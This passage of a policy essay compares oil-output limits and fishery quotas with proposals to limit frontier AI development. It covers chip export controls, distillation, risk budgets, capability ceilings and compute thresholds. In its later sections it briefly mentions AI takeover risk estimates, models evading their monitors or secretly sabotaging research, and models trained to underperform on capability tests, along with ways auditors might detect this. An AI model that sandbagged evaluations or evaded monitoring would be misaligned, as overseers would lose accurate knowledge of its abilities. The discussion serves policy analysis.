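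The dispute over north-east Atlantic mackerel shows how much that omission matters. The fish moved north and west in the 2000s. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008, according to *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the scientific body that advises governments in the region. Iceland and the Faroe Islands wanted shares that reflected where the fish now lived, while the European Union and Norway preferred shares based on past catches. The dispute resembles the one in Texas over whether to set quotas by well or by acreage. It gave every government a reason to keep its catch high, since a large catch supports a claim to a large share.

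Since 2010, governments have had no common quota for the whole stock. Each has set its own, and the total has exceeded the scientific advice every year. The table gives figures for selected years, in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Most that ICES advised | Sum of the quotas that governments declared | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
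| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) |

The main problem was a race among the governments rather than cheating by individual boats, which mostly kept within their quotas. Catches averaged 39 percent more than scientists advised. By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen so low that scientists could no longer count on it to reproduce well, and ICES advised a 70 percent cut for 2026, to 174,357 tonnes.

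Norway, the Faroe Islands and the United Kingdom agreed on mackerel quotas in 2024, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024). Iceland joined them in a wider deal on 15 December 2025. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a catch limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 71 percent above the advised catch, and gives the four parties 79.45 percent of that limit. The deal runs through 2028, after which a party can leave on 12 months' notice.

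The remaining 20.55 percent had to cover the European Union, Greenland and Russia, but Russia alone took 22.5 percent. If the EU and Greenland had kept their 2024 shares of the catch, about 18 and 2 percent, the claims would have come to roughly 121 percent of a limit that was already too high.

In December EU members accepted the 70 percent cut, but within months they raised their quota to match those of Britain, Norway and others, after talks failed to persuade these neighbours to follow, Black Belt News Network reported. While it kept to the cut, the EU was in the position of an oil-field owner who pumps slowly beside a faster neighbour.

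Yet *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute (Havforskningsinstituttet), expects the total catch to fall to around 400,000 tonnes in 2026, about half that of 2025 but still more than twice what ICES advised. The spawning stock is now just above the critical level, and ICES has doubled its advice for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes. Even if governments follow that advice, there is a 33 percent risk that the stock will drop below the critical level again in 2028.

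Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, gives the four states too much credit when he says the improvement vindicated their decision (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). The Norwegian institute attributes the improvement partly to a decent number of two-year-old fish joining the stock, which no government brought about. The stock is down 72 percent since 2016, according to a campaign group quoted in NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026). In June 2026, before the better news, five governments also asked for catch rules that would keep some fishing open even if the stock was below safe limits, according to ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026).

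### Pressure on those who stay outside

Several of the mackerel states have begun to act against Russia, which set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. Its other members must not refuel Russian boats carrying mackerel above that limit or take fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to these boats, as Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reported in June.

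Congress backed Texas against hot oil in much the same way. The restrictions could hurt Russian boats, which have usually taken about 90 percent of their mackerel in international waters. But Russia has ports of its own. The cap also took effect only on 28 August, so the 2026 catch will provide little evidence of how well it works.

Hostile governments can still share a fish stock. In October 2026, Norway and Russia agreed on Barents Sea quotas for 2027 while in open conflict over access to ports and fishing grounds (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). They raised the cod limit by 14 percent to 325,000 tonnes and the haddock limit by 18 percent to 180,000 tonnes (Sedova, 2026, *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*), and approved a joint research programme. There are only two main parties, and they settled how to split the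 cod in the 1970s, so each year they have to agree only on the total.

The many countries that fish for Atlantic yellowfin tuna failed again in November 2026 to agree on how to divide the catch, although they had exceeded the total limit for 12 years in a row (Bylett 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*). Together with the mackerel and cod cases, this suggests that friendly relations matter less than the number of parties and whether they have agreed on shares.

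### Chips as a boundary

A country can enforce a two-hundred-mile limit because its patrols can see who has crossed it. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it in another country. The chips for training models are easier to control. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of these, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

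The United States began to control this supply chain in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Later rules covered more chips, more machines and more Chinese companies. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how the rules also bound foreign firms and so drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes.

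One way Chinese developers got around US export controls was to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the rule's terms. The US response is a little like that of Iceland, which moved its fishing limit outwards each time foreigners kept fishing just outside it.

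The essay in The Cairo Review argues that the controls have failed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite them, and China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need. But the essay also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it wanted. This suggests that the controls slow Chinese developers without stopping them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely.

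Even perfect chip controls would do only half of what an exclusive economic zone does, because they would keep foreigners out without limiting domestic developers. In 1977, Canada likewise expelled most foreign trawlers and then expanded its own fleet. Chip controls could give the United States more time to slow down safely, but they could equally give its companies more room to race one another, and the rules don't determine which.

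The zones were also easier for other countries to accept than chip controls are. Any country with a coast could claim one, so most governments gained something by recognising everyone else's. China gains nothing by accepting the American controls, and it is investing heavily in chips of its own. If it succeeds, the controls will no longer limit its access to chips. Iceland's zone did not have this weakness because it depended on geography, which Britain could not change.

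### Distillation and drainage

Just as oil could flow under a property line, AI capability can cross a boundary drawn around chips through a product that anyone may buy. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which it may collect by sending a rival's model a huge number of questions. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities, and its developer avoids part of the research that produced them.

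On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

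Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The article's sources disagree about how much it matters. One American official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three are anonymous. American officials have a motive to attribute China's progress to copying, and people close to the Chinese companies have a motive to attribute it to skill.

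The Chinese defence is close to the rule of capture. The Pennsylvania judges told a landowner whose gas was flowing to the neighbour to "go and do likewise", and a developer that trains its model on answers a rival sells could give the rival the same advice. The comparison is limited because an American company still has its model after a competitor has distilled it, whereas a landowner loses the oil that a neighbour drains. The company loses part of its lead, and with it some of the profit it expected from the research.

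The defences differ as well. An oil producer could protect a lease only by pumping faster, while an AI company can block suspicious accounts, hide its models' reasoning or keep its best model for internal use. It can also slow down, because rivals can't distil a model that an American company hasn't built, whereas an oil producer that slowed down would have lost its oil.

### Whether a national limit gives China the lead

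The usual objection to an American limit on AI is that China would overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The oil and mackerel cases support this objection. Texas lost sales to states that did not limit their output, and the EU gave up its mackerel cut when its neighbours kept fishing.

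The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that American restraint would slow China too. It estimates that the US leads by about four to eight months, but that Chinese developers would need around a year to catch up if American ones stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods.

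Suppose the American lead is six months and stays constant while both countries advance at full speed. If China needs twelve months to close it after an American halt, its developers would be advancing at half speed without American work to copy. The table assumes that the contribution from copying is proportional to the speed of American progress.

| American speed | Months for China to catch up if copying does not matter | Months if half of China's speed comes from copying |
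|---|---|---|
| Full | Never | Never |
| Three quarters | 24 | 48 |
| Half | 12 | 24 |
| Stopped | 6 | 12 |

Copying doubles the time available in each case, and a moderate slowdown could last for years. The real figures could be better or worse. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time after a halt, and their government might respond by spending more. The one-year estimate is also a judgement by people who want the United States to slow down. But their critics need an estimate too, because their objection depends on how well China can advance alone.

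AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a faster race might produce a dangerous system that China soon steals. A company that slowed down while improving its security could end up with a longer lead when the lead matters most.

All this supports a temporary national limit, which is all the group claims. It thinks American restraint alone could gain about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. In its illustrative calculation, the chance that AI takes control from humans is 75 percent if the United States develops it at full speed, and about 40 percent if the country slows as much as it can while staying ahead of China. These numbers are guesses, but the gap between 40 percent and a tolerable risk indicates how much a rival outside the law could matter.

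Katzke and Futerman question whether China would want to keep racing. They argue that, unlike the owners of the two oil leases, each government would hold back if it expected the other to, because a race to superintelligence could end in war or loss of control for both. If they are right, each side mainly needs proof that the other is holding back. Their argument assumes that both governments see the danger the same way, and there is little sign so far that they do. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported in September that neither president seemed interested in a slowdown.

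China called the American companies' pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The Chinese experts in Qi's article in a state newspaper said that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. They have some grounds for this, since Anthropic combined its call for pacing with a call to block chip sales to China. Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown is more than a way to keep it behind.

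### The British proposal for a compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) outlines the compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

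The outline sets no limit on how fast AI may advance and contains nothing to divide between countries. It resembles the Fish Stocks Agreement in this way, since governments promised there to cooperate and exchange information but left the shares for later. That may be the only way to start, and disclosure would help any future limit. But the mackerel states had scientific advice, catch data and regular meetings throughout the 15 years they overfished.

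If the compact limited speed, countries would also dispute their shares under it. If every country slowed down in proportion, the United States would keep its lead, and China could object, as Iceland did over mackerel, that the rule rewards whoever got there first. If the agreement instead let China catch up before both countries slowed down, American companies would give up the lead that makes them willing to consider a limit.

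## Choosing the limit: maximum efficient rate and maximum sustainable yield

Before governments can divide a limit among producers, they have to set it, and producers will challenge one that seems arbitrary. After losing in federal court in 1931, the Texas Railroad Commission needed a level of output that it could defend on physical grounds. Oil engineers eventually offered the maximum efficient rate, the fastest rate at which producers can draw on a reservoir without reducing the total amount of oil they recover. The maximum sustainable yield served the same purpose in fishing.

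### How engineers set a rate for a reservoir

The California Public Resources Code adds economic conditions to this definition. Existing wells must be able to sustain the rate economically for a reasonable period, and losing oil counts only if the oil was worth recovering. Suppose engineers expect a reservoir to yield 50 million barrels in total at any rate up to 20,000 barrels a day, and less at any higher rate. Its maximum efficient rate is then 20,000 barrels a day.

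To estimate the maximum efficient rate, engineers test wells at different speeds. If faster pumping brings up much more gas or water with each barrel of oil, the well is probably bypassing oil it could have recovered. US offshore regulators may set a rate if fast production could reduce the total amount eventually recovered. The Code of Federal Regulations' *May the Regional Supervisor limit my well or reservoir production rates?* bases that rate on well tests, gas-to-oil and water-to-oil ratios, and equipment limits, among other things. In California, a committee of oil producers recommended a rate for each pool, according to the California Public Resources Code's *Recommendation Of Maximum Efficient Rates Of Production* (2007).

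The rate varies because reservoirs release their oil in different ways. *A Study of the Sensitivity of Oil Recovery to Production Rate* (Beveridge, Coats and colleagues, 1974) explains that expanding fluids, or advancing water or gas, push out about the same amount of oil at any production rate. Other processes need time. In gravity drainage, oil slowly separates from the lighter gas and heavier water around it. In imbibition, the rock soaks up water and releases oil. Fast production reduces recovery most in fields that depend on these processes.

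Beveridge and colleagues also simulated five oil pools in Alberta, where output had risen sharply, and found that faster production did not reduce final recovery in any of them and usually increased it slightly. This doesn't show that the early Texas producers were right, because water maintained the pressure in all the simulated pools. The Swan Hills simulations also favoured faster wells, because they treated a well as finished when it fell to 5 barrels of oil a day. A well pumping 392 barrels of fluid a day reached that limit when about 1.3 percent of the fluid was oil, but one pumping 3,920 could continue down to 0.13 percent. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that slower production always recovers more oil.

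The number also depends on what producers are trying to maximise. At Elk Hills, a Californian field that the US government owned jointly with Chevron, a 1976 law required production at the maximum efficient rate, so the operator pumped gas back underground to push out more oil. *Naval Petroleum Reserve* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, cited an estimate that selling the gas from one reservoir instead could increase profit by up to $135 million, even allowing for 5.2 million barrels of oil left behind. The report agreed with the Energy Department's lawyers that the maximum efficient rate was outdated. But the most profitable rate changes with prices, so it would be a less stable basis for a legal limit.

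Even with a settled goal, the maximum efficient rate was only an estimate. *26R reservoir, recomended MER*, about one of the Elk Hills reservoirs, took the existing policy on gas injection as given and treated 20,000 barrels a day as the bottom of a range. According to GAO's *Naval Petroleum Reserves-1*, inaccurate production data had probably led to a miscalculation of the rate at Elk Hills.

### The largest catch that a stock can replace

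Scientists put the maximum sustainable yield into mathematical form in the 1930s, and most regional fishing bodies now use it, according to Tsikliras and Froese (2019). The simplest version assumes logistic growth. Let *N* be the weight of the stock, *K* the greatest weight that its waters can support, and *r* the rate at which a very small stock grows. Each year the stock grows by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

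A small stock adds little because it has few fish to breed, and a stock close to *K* adds little because the fish compete for food and space. Growth peaks where its derivative with respect to *N*, *r*(1 − 2*N*/*K*), equals zero, which is at *N* = *K*/2. At that size the stock grows by *rK*/4 a year, and boats can take that much every year without shrinking it.

If *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 1,000,000 tonnes, the maximum sustainable yield is 100,000 tonnes a year. If a manager overestimates *K* at 1,300,000 tonnes, the formula gives a limit of 130,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the stock can replace at any size. The table compares the two limits, in thousands of tonnes.

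| Stock | Yearly growth | Change if boats take 100 | Change if boats take 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64 | −36 | −66 |
| 400 | 96 | −4 | −34 |
| 500 | 100 | 0 | −30 |
| 600 | 96 | −4 | −34 |
| 800 | 64 | −36 | −66 |

Under the higher limit, a stock of 500,000 tonnes disappears in about ten years, but it shrinks by only 6 percent in the first year, which a survey could easily miss.

Even the correct limit is dangerous if managers never change it. If a bad breeding year leaves 400,000 tonnes, the stock grows by only 96,000, and boats that keep taking 100,000 will drive it down faster each year. Setting the catch as a proportion of the stock is safer. A limit of one fifth allows a catch of 100,000 tonnes from a stock of 500,000, but only 80,000 from a stock of 400,000, which lets the stock recover. Managers still need a good estimate of the current stock, which Canada lacked for its northern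 cod.

### An epitaph and a new role

The maximum sustainable yield was appealing because it gave managers catch targets "on an objective scientific basis", as Gulland and Boerema wrote in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* (1973). They thought this yield was not enough where the biology was complex, and suggested other measures, such as the catch that would leave a stock at its present size. The underlying models assume that a given amount of fishing eventually produces the same catch every year, according to FAO, the United Nations food agency, but real stocks have good and bad years.

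In 1977 the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin published what he called an epitaph for maximum sustainable yield. He argued that boats often catch several stocks together, so a rate of fishing that suits the most productive stock can wipe out the others. Managers also can't maximise the catch of every species at once when some eat others. A fleet that takes as much capelin as possible leaves less food for cod.

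Economists usually prefer a smaller catch because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them. Suppose fish sell for a price *p* per tonne, and catching a tonne costs exactly that much when the stock is down to a break-even level *B*. If the cost per tonne falls in proportion as the stock grows, the yearly profit from a steady catch is

*p*(1 − *B*/*N*) × *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

which is greatest when *N* = (*K* + *B*)/2. In the example above, with *B* at 200,000 tonnes, the best stock is 600,000 tonnes instead of 500,000, and the best catch is 96,000 tonnes. The fleet lands 4 percent less fish but does 20 percent less fishing. At $2,000 a tonne, its profit rises from $120 million to $128 million. This argument doesn't always protect fish, however. As the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973, an owner who cares little about future income can profit by destroying a stock that breeds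 slowly, such as whales.

Governments responded to the critics by changing the maximum sustainable yield from a target to a limit. Under the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, managers should keep fishing below the rate that produces this yield. Scientists also define a minimum safe stock and a higher warning level that allows for errors in their estimates. Managers should start cutting the catch when the stock falls below the warning level. These precautionary reference points address much of Larkin's worry about overfishing, but they deal less well with species that eat each other. Governments can also still ignore the scientists' advice, as the mackerel dispute showed.

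### How Texas set output by market demand

Mackerel quotas were too high for the stock, but Texas oil limits were often much lower than needed to protect the reservoirs, because the Railroad Commission based them on market demand. The commission controlled 35 to 45 percent of American oil and gas production between 1930 and the 1970s, according to *Origins of the Texas Railroad Commission's Power to Control Production of Petroleum* (2011).

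The commission adjusted output by changing how many days a year regulated wells could produce. The table uses figures that the economist Alfred Kahn gave to a Senate subcommittee in 1969, published in *The Combined Effects of Prorationing, the Depletion Allowance and Import Quotas* (Kahn 1970).

| Year | Days of production allowed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 366 | High demand after the war |
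| 1950 | 230 | Growing surplus capacity |
| 1952 | 261 | Korean War |
| 1954 | 194 | Mild recession |
| 1958 | 122 | First full year after the Suez Canal reopened |
| 1962 | 97 | Lowest point |

Concern for final recovery cannot explain these changes, because a reservoir does not become more fragile in a recession. Oil companies also raised prices in 1953 and 1957 while the industry had growing spare capacity. According to Kahn, a large company that both produced and bought oil would announce a higher buying price, and if other large buyers followed, the commission would cut output by enough to sustain the higher price.

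The high price then attracted more drilling, which created more idle wells and raised the average cost of a barrel. Kahn argued that this was why the industry could always cite rising costs when it wanted another price increase. Texas also gave deeper wells bigger quotas because they cost more, whereas a competitive market would have favoured the cheaper oil. Under the 1965 schedule for wells spaced 40 acres apart, a well less than 2,000 feet deep was allowed 74 barrels a day, while one at 14,000 feet was allowed 400.

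Rising demand eventually used up the surplus. In March 1972 the commission set the allowable level at 100 percent of what the rules otherwise permitted, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*. Two weeks later it exempted East Texas from the increase until it could study the field. Elsewhere in the state, a well could now produce as much as possible without reducing the total oil recovered, according to The Texas Observer (1982). In November 1976 the commission briefly returned to market-demand limits and cut the allowable to 99 percent, hoping to press the federal government to encourage energy saving and more drilling.

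### Why Texas refused to cut output in 2020

In the spring of 2020 the coronavirus pandemic sharply reduced demand for oil while Saudi Arabia was raising its output in a dispute with Russia. On 30 March two Texas producers, Pioneer and Parsley, asked the commission to limit output again, according to Baker McKenzie's *Impressions from the Texas Railroad Commission's historic 5 May 2020 decision*. They proposed a cut of 20 percent, or about 1 million barrels a day.

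Hart Energy reported that one of the three commissioners, Ryan Sitton, supported a temporary cut, provided that other states and countries cut another 4 million barrels a day and that only operators producing more than 1,000 barrels a day faced limits. Sitton argued that the commission had a duty to act if the surplus counted as waste. Opponents replied that Texas alone could hardly affect a world surplus and lacked the capacity to enforce a limit. Commissioner Christi Craddick also expected lawsuits. The chairman, Wayne Christian, said, "I refuse to implement an antiquated policy simply because it exists." The Texas Tribune's *Texas agency won't cut oil production despite cratering prices* (2020) reports these arguments.

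The Railroad Commission of Texas dismissed the request by two votes to one on 5 May. Its statement, *Christian Votes No on Proration* (2020), reports that refineries and pipelines still had room for about 71 million barrels, enough to hold a surplus the size of the proposed cut for 71 days. It was therefore hard to argue that oil was about to go to waste for lack of storage. The bigger difference from the 1960s was foreign competition. Federal import controls had once protected the Texas limit, but in 2020 a cut by Texas alone would mostly have helped producers elsewhere.

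### Whether conservation was a cover for a cartel

The charge that Texas ran a cartel in the name of conservation is largely right for 1948 to 1972. The limit followed demand, kept prices up, and exempted many small wells from cuts. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) describes the state limits of 1933 to 1972 as an interstate oil cartel and examines how politics restricted Texas's part in it.

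Supporters were often open about their concern for the price, so "cover" is too strong a word. Kramer quotes the lawyer Northcutt Ely, who wrote in 1938 that producers had to restrict output to avoid both physical waste and "the demoralization of markets". The distinction between preventing waste and supporting the price mattered mainly in court. When the Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's limits in 1932, it accepted that producing more than the market could take led to wasteful storage, and it treated any effect on price as incidental.

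The political scientist David Prindle later defended the commission by arguing that oil reserves had become so valuable that keeping them was worth any cost. The review in The Texas Observer objected that Texas wells in the 1960s averaged about 15 barrels a day when many could have produced hundreds or thousands. Kahn had already answered a similar defence, which held that a lower price would force small wells to close and permanently lose their oil. He pointed out that 20,000 wells in Pennsylvania stayed open while producing less than half a barrel a day each. He added that if saving oil justified any cost, a price of $10 a barrel would be even better than $3.

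The damage at Hendrick showed that the race was real, and some limit was justified. In 1972 the commission stopped restricting output to match demand but kept the rules that protected recovery, so it could have separated the two policies earlier. Companies that ask for limits on AI face the same suspicion, and the best evidence for or against it will be what makes the limit rise and fall.

### Tying an AI limit to safety research

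An AI regulator has no number like *K*/2 to work from. Pumping oil too fast reduces the total recovered from a reservoir, but no known pace of AI development maximizes total progress. The regulator would have to base the limit on danger, which is much harder to measure.

One possibility is to let AI advance only as fast as safety research does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the systems they build next won't destroy humanity. He thinks it reasonable to forbid a company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards.

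To set the pace this way, regulators would need evidence that safety methods will work on the next model, not just on existing ones. For example, researchers could plant a dangerous tendency in a model and see whether other researchers found it. But finding a planted flaw would not prove that they could find one that arose by itself in a more capable model.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, since most projects do some of both. It suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and to publish the results. The minimum might start at 5 percent and rise to 25. A company would gain little by disguising other work as safety research, because its rivals could use whatever it published. This rule is easier to enforce than a required pace of discovery, but it doesn't guarantee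 that the research will succeed.

A strict limit could also slow the safety research it is supposed to help. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of that research, so researchers may need fairly capable models. He also worries that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and accepts that these harms could sometimes outweigh the benefit. He still favours preparing to slow down but rejects the view that safety researchers should drop technical work and campaign almost entirely for restraint.

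### A budget for risk

A regulator could instead limit the risk directly. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep that chance below a set level, but could advance quickly whenever it showed that this was safe.

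The group offers 1 percent a month as an illustration. It starts from its estimate of a 40 percent total risk under American restraint, and assumes three leading companies and a dangerous period that would last 18 months at full speed. If each company ran a 1 percent risk in each of those months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42 percent, close to the 40 percent estimate.

But the rule is meant to slow AI down, so the dangerous period would last longer. If it lasted 30 months, the same monthly budget would allow a combined risk of 60 percent. To stay at 40 percent, the regulator would have to cut the budget to less than 0.6 percent a month. A monthly budget therefore also needs a cap on total risk.

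A mistake by the assessors would matter as much as the fishery manager's mistake about *K*. If they put the risk at 1 percent a month when it was really 2 percent, the combined risk over 18 months would be 66 percent. They could compare their forecasts of smaller incidents, such as models evading their monitors, with what happened, but they couldn't check their takeover forecasts this way because no takeover has occurred.

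The group calls its own threshold enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Supporters of a halt, such as Barnett and Scher, are unlikely to accept 1 percent a month, and people who think an AI takeover is very unlikely will see little reason for a budget. The group also warns that companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

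The budget also depends partly on what rivals do. The group would tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. In this respect it resembles the Texas market-demand limit more than the maximum efficient rate, because the budget can change even when the danger has not.

### A ceiling on capability

A ceiling on model capability is simpler to enforce, provided regulators can measure capability. The AI Futures Project suggests applying the ceiling only to models that companies use for AI research, since those could speed up progress the most. Its preferred version would let companies do this research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The ceiling would then rise over time, and the public would probably get each model before companies used it to build the next one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept this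 rule, because it would slow progress very little if they are right.

Setting a fixed ceiling would require evidence about the level at which models become dangerous, such as tests of whether a model can secretly sabotage the research it is helping with. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin at roughly the point when AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits would do much good now.

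Companies might train models to do badly on the tests. The group expects auditors to catch this by training a model further on the same tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. The group's main objection to a ceiling is that it treats safe and dangerous models of equal ability alike, so the ceiling doesn't reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design. The group would therefore prefer a well-run risk budget, though it admits that a budget would be harder to run well.

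A ceiling still seems the best place to start, because a court or a rival could check whether a company had broken it. Regulators could set it below the level they expect to be dangerous, as fishery scientists allow a margin above the minimum safe stock. They could also state in advance what evidence would justify raising or lowering it, so that companies could not easily get it changed to protect their profits.

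## Counting what is limited: barrels, fish and AI capability

A court or a rival can check whether a limit is being obeyed only if somebody can count what it limits. Regulators could usually count oil and fish, because both are bulky and producers have to move them through places where others can measure them. Some producers cheated anyway, and their methods show what kinds of cheating an AI limit would have to withstand.

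### How officials counted oil

Oil from a well goes first into a storage tank on the lease. In the 1930s the pipeline company that bought the oil sent a gauger, who measured the depth of the oil in the tank with a tape, took its temperature and tested a sample for water and sediment. A table for each tank converted the depth into barrels of 42 gallons. The gauger measured again after the oil had run into the pipeline and wrote the difference on a ticket, which determined the payment. An error would have cost either the buyer or the seller money, so the ticket was fairly reliable before any regulator looked at it.

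That protection disappeared when the buyer wanted hot oil too. Dozens of small refineries near the East Texas field bought the oil cheaply and sold the gasoline. Operators laid hidden pipes to bypass the gauges, and some fitted valves that turned the wrong way, so that an inspector would mistake an open valve for a closed one.

Officials then began checking the oil as it left the field, which was easier than watching thousands of wells. A shipper needed a permit, called a tender, certifying that the oil was legal. A federal board began issuing tenders in East Texas in late 1934, and the 1935 hot oil law gave the system a firmer basis. The oil's bulk made it easier to check, since a railway tank car held only about 200 barrels and the 100,000 barrels of hot oil a day that Time reported in 1934 would have filled some 500 cars. Refining the oil first did not hide it completely, because an inspector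 could use a refinery's gasoline to estimate how much crude it had used.

### How officials count fish

Alaska counts halibut mainly at the dock. Crews must give notice before they land fish under a quota, and a government-registered buyer reports the weight. Officials then subtract that weight from the quota holder's allowance. As with the gauger's ticket, the buyer and seller usually have opposite interests in the reported weight.

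Dock records miss the fish that crews throw back dead. A crew may discard small fish to save its quota for larger ones that sell for more, or discard a species for which it has no quota. In 2019 the FAO estimated worldwide discards at about 9 million tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of the catch. Observers on board can count discards, but they are expensive, and crews may behave better while being watched. Satellite tracking helps to police closed areas by showing where a boat went, but it doesn't show what the boat caught.

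British Columbia uses cameras on its halibut boats. Reviewers compare a random tenth of the fishing events on video with the skipper's logbook, and a serious mismatch can lead to a full review at the skipper's expense. The reviewers have a 10 percent chance of checking any one falsified entry, but if a skipper falsifies ten, the chance that they check at least one is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

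Carlos Rafael, who owned a large fishing fleet in New Bedford, Massachusetts, got around the dock records by also owning the company that bought the fish, so he could make the fleet's records and the buyer's records match. Between 2012 and January 2016 he misreported about 783,000 pounds of fish, mostly by recording species with tight limits as haddock or other plentiful fish. The scheme came out after he explained it to undercover federal agents posing as buyers for the business. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2017.

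### Four tests for a limit

The oil and fishing cases suggest four tests for anything a law might limit:

- Two inspectors who count it separately get about the same number.
- It rises and falls with the harm that the law is trying to prevent.
- It has to pass a place where someone independent of the producer can count it.
- Cheating comes to light while officials can still prevent the harm or take back the gain.

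Oil does well on every criterion except the second, because a barrel from a well that wastes gas damages the reservoir more than a barrel from a careful one. Landed fish are easy to weigh, but their weight understates the harm when crews discard a lot of their catch. Rafael's fish went through a checkpoint that wasn't independent, so the fraud lasted about four years.

Late detection also weakens penalties. A cheat who gains *g* dollars a day for *T* days, with a probability *p* of paying a fine *F*, profits on average if *gT* is greater than *pF*. Under the 1933 federal ban on hot oil, the maximum fine was $1,000. A producer who shipped 500 illegal barrels a day at 85 cents would have taken in more than that in three days. Prison and confiscation were stronger deterrents. With AI, the most serious harm might happen before anyone could impose a penalty.

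### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model it is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. With 500 billion values and 30 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can check this total against the hardware. If 20,000 chips each average 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run should take about 130 days.

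Lawmakers have used this number because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The table gives the main thresholds as of December 2026.

| Law | Threshold, in operations | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
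| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Similar duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |

None of these laws limits how much computing a developer may use. Their thresholds only identify models that need more scrutiny. In June 2026, Amodei proposed using a threshold more strictly, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Models above it would have to pass outside tests for four kinds of danger, and the government could block their release.

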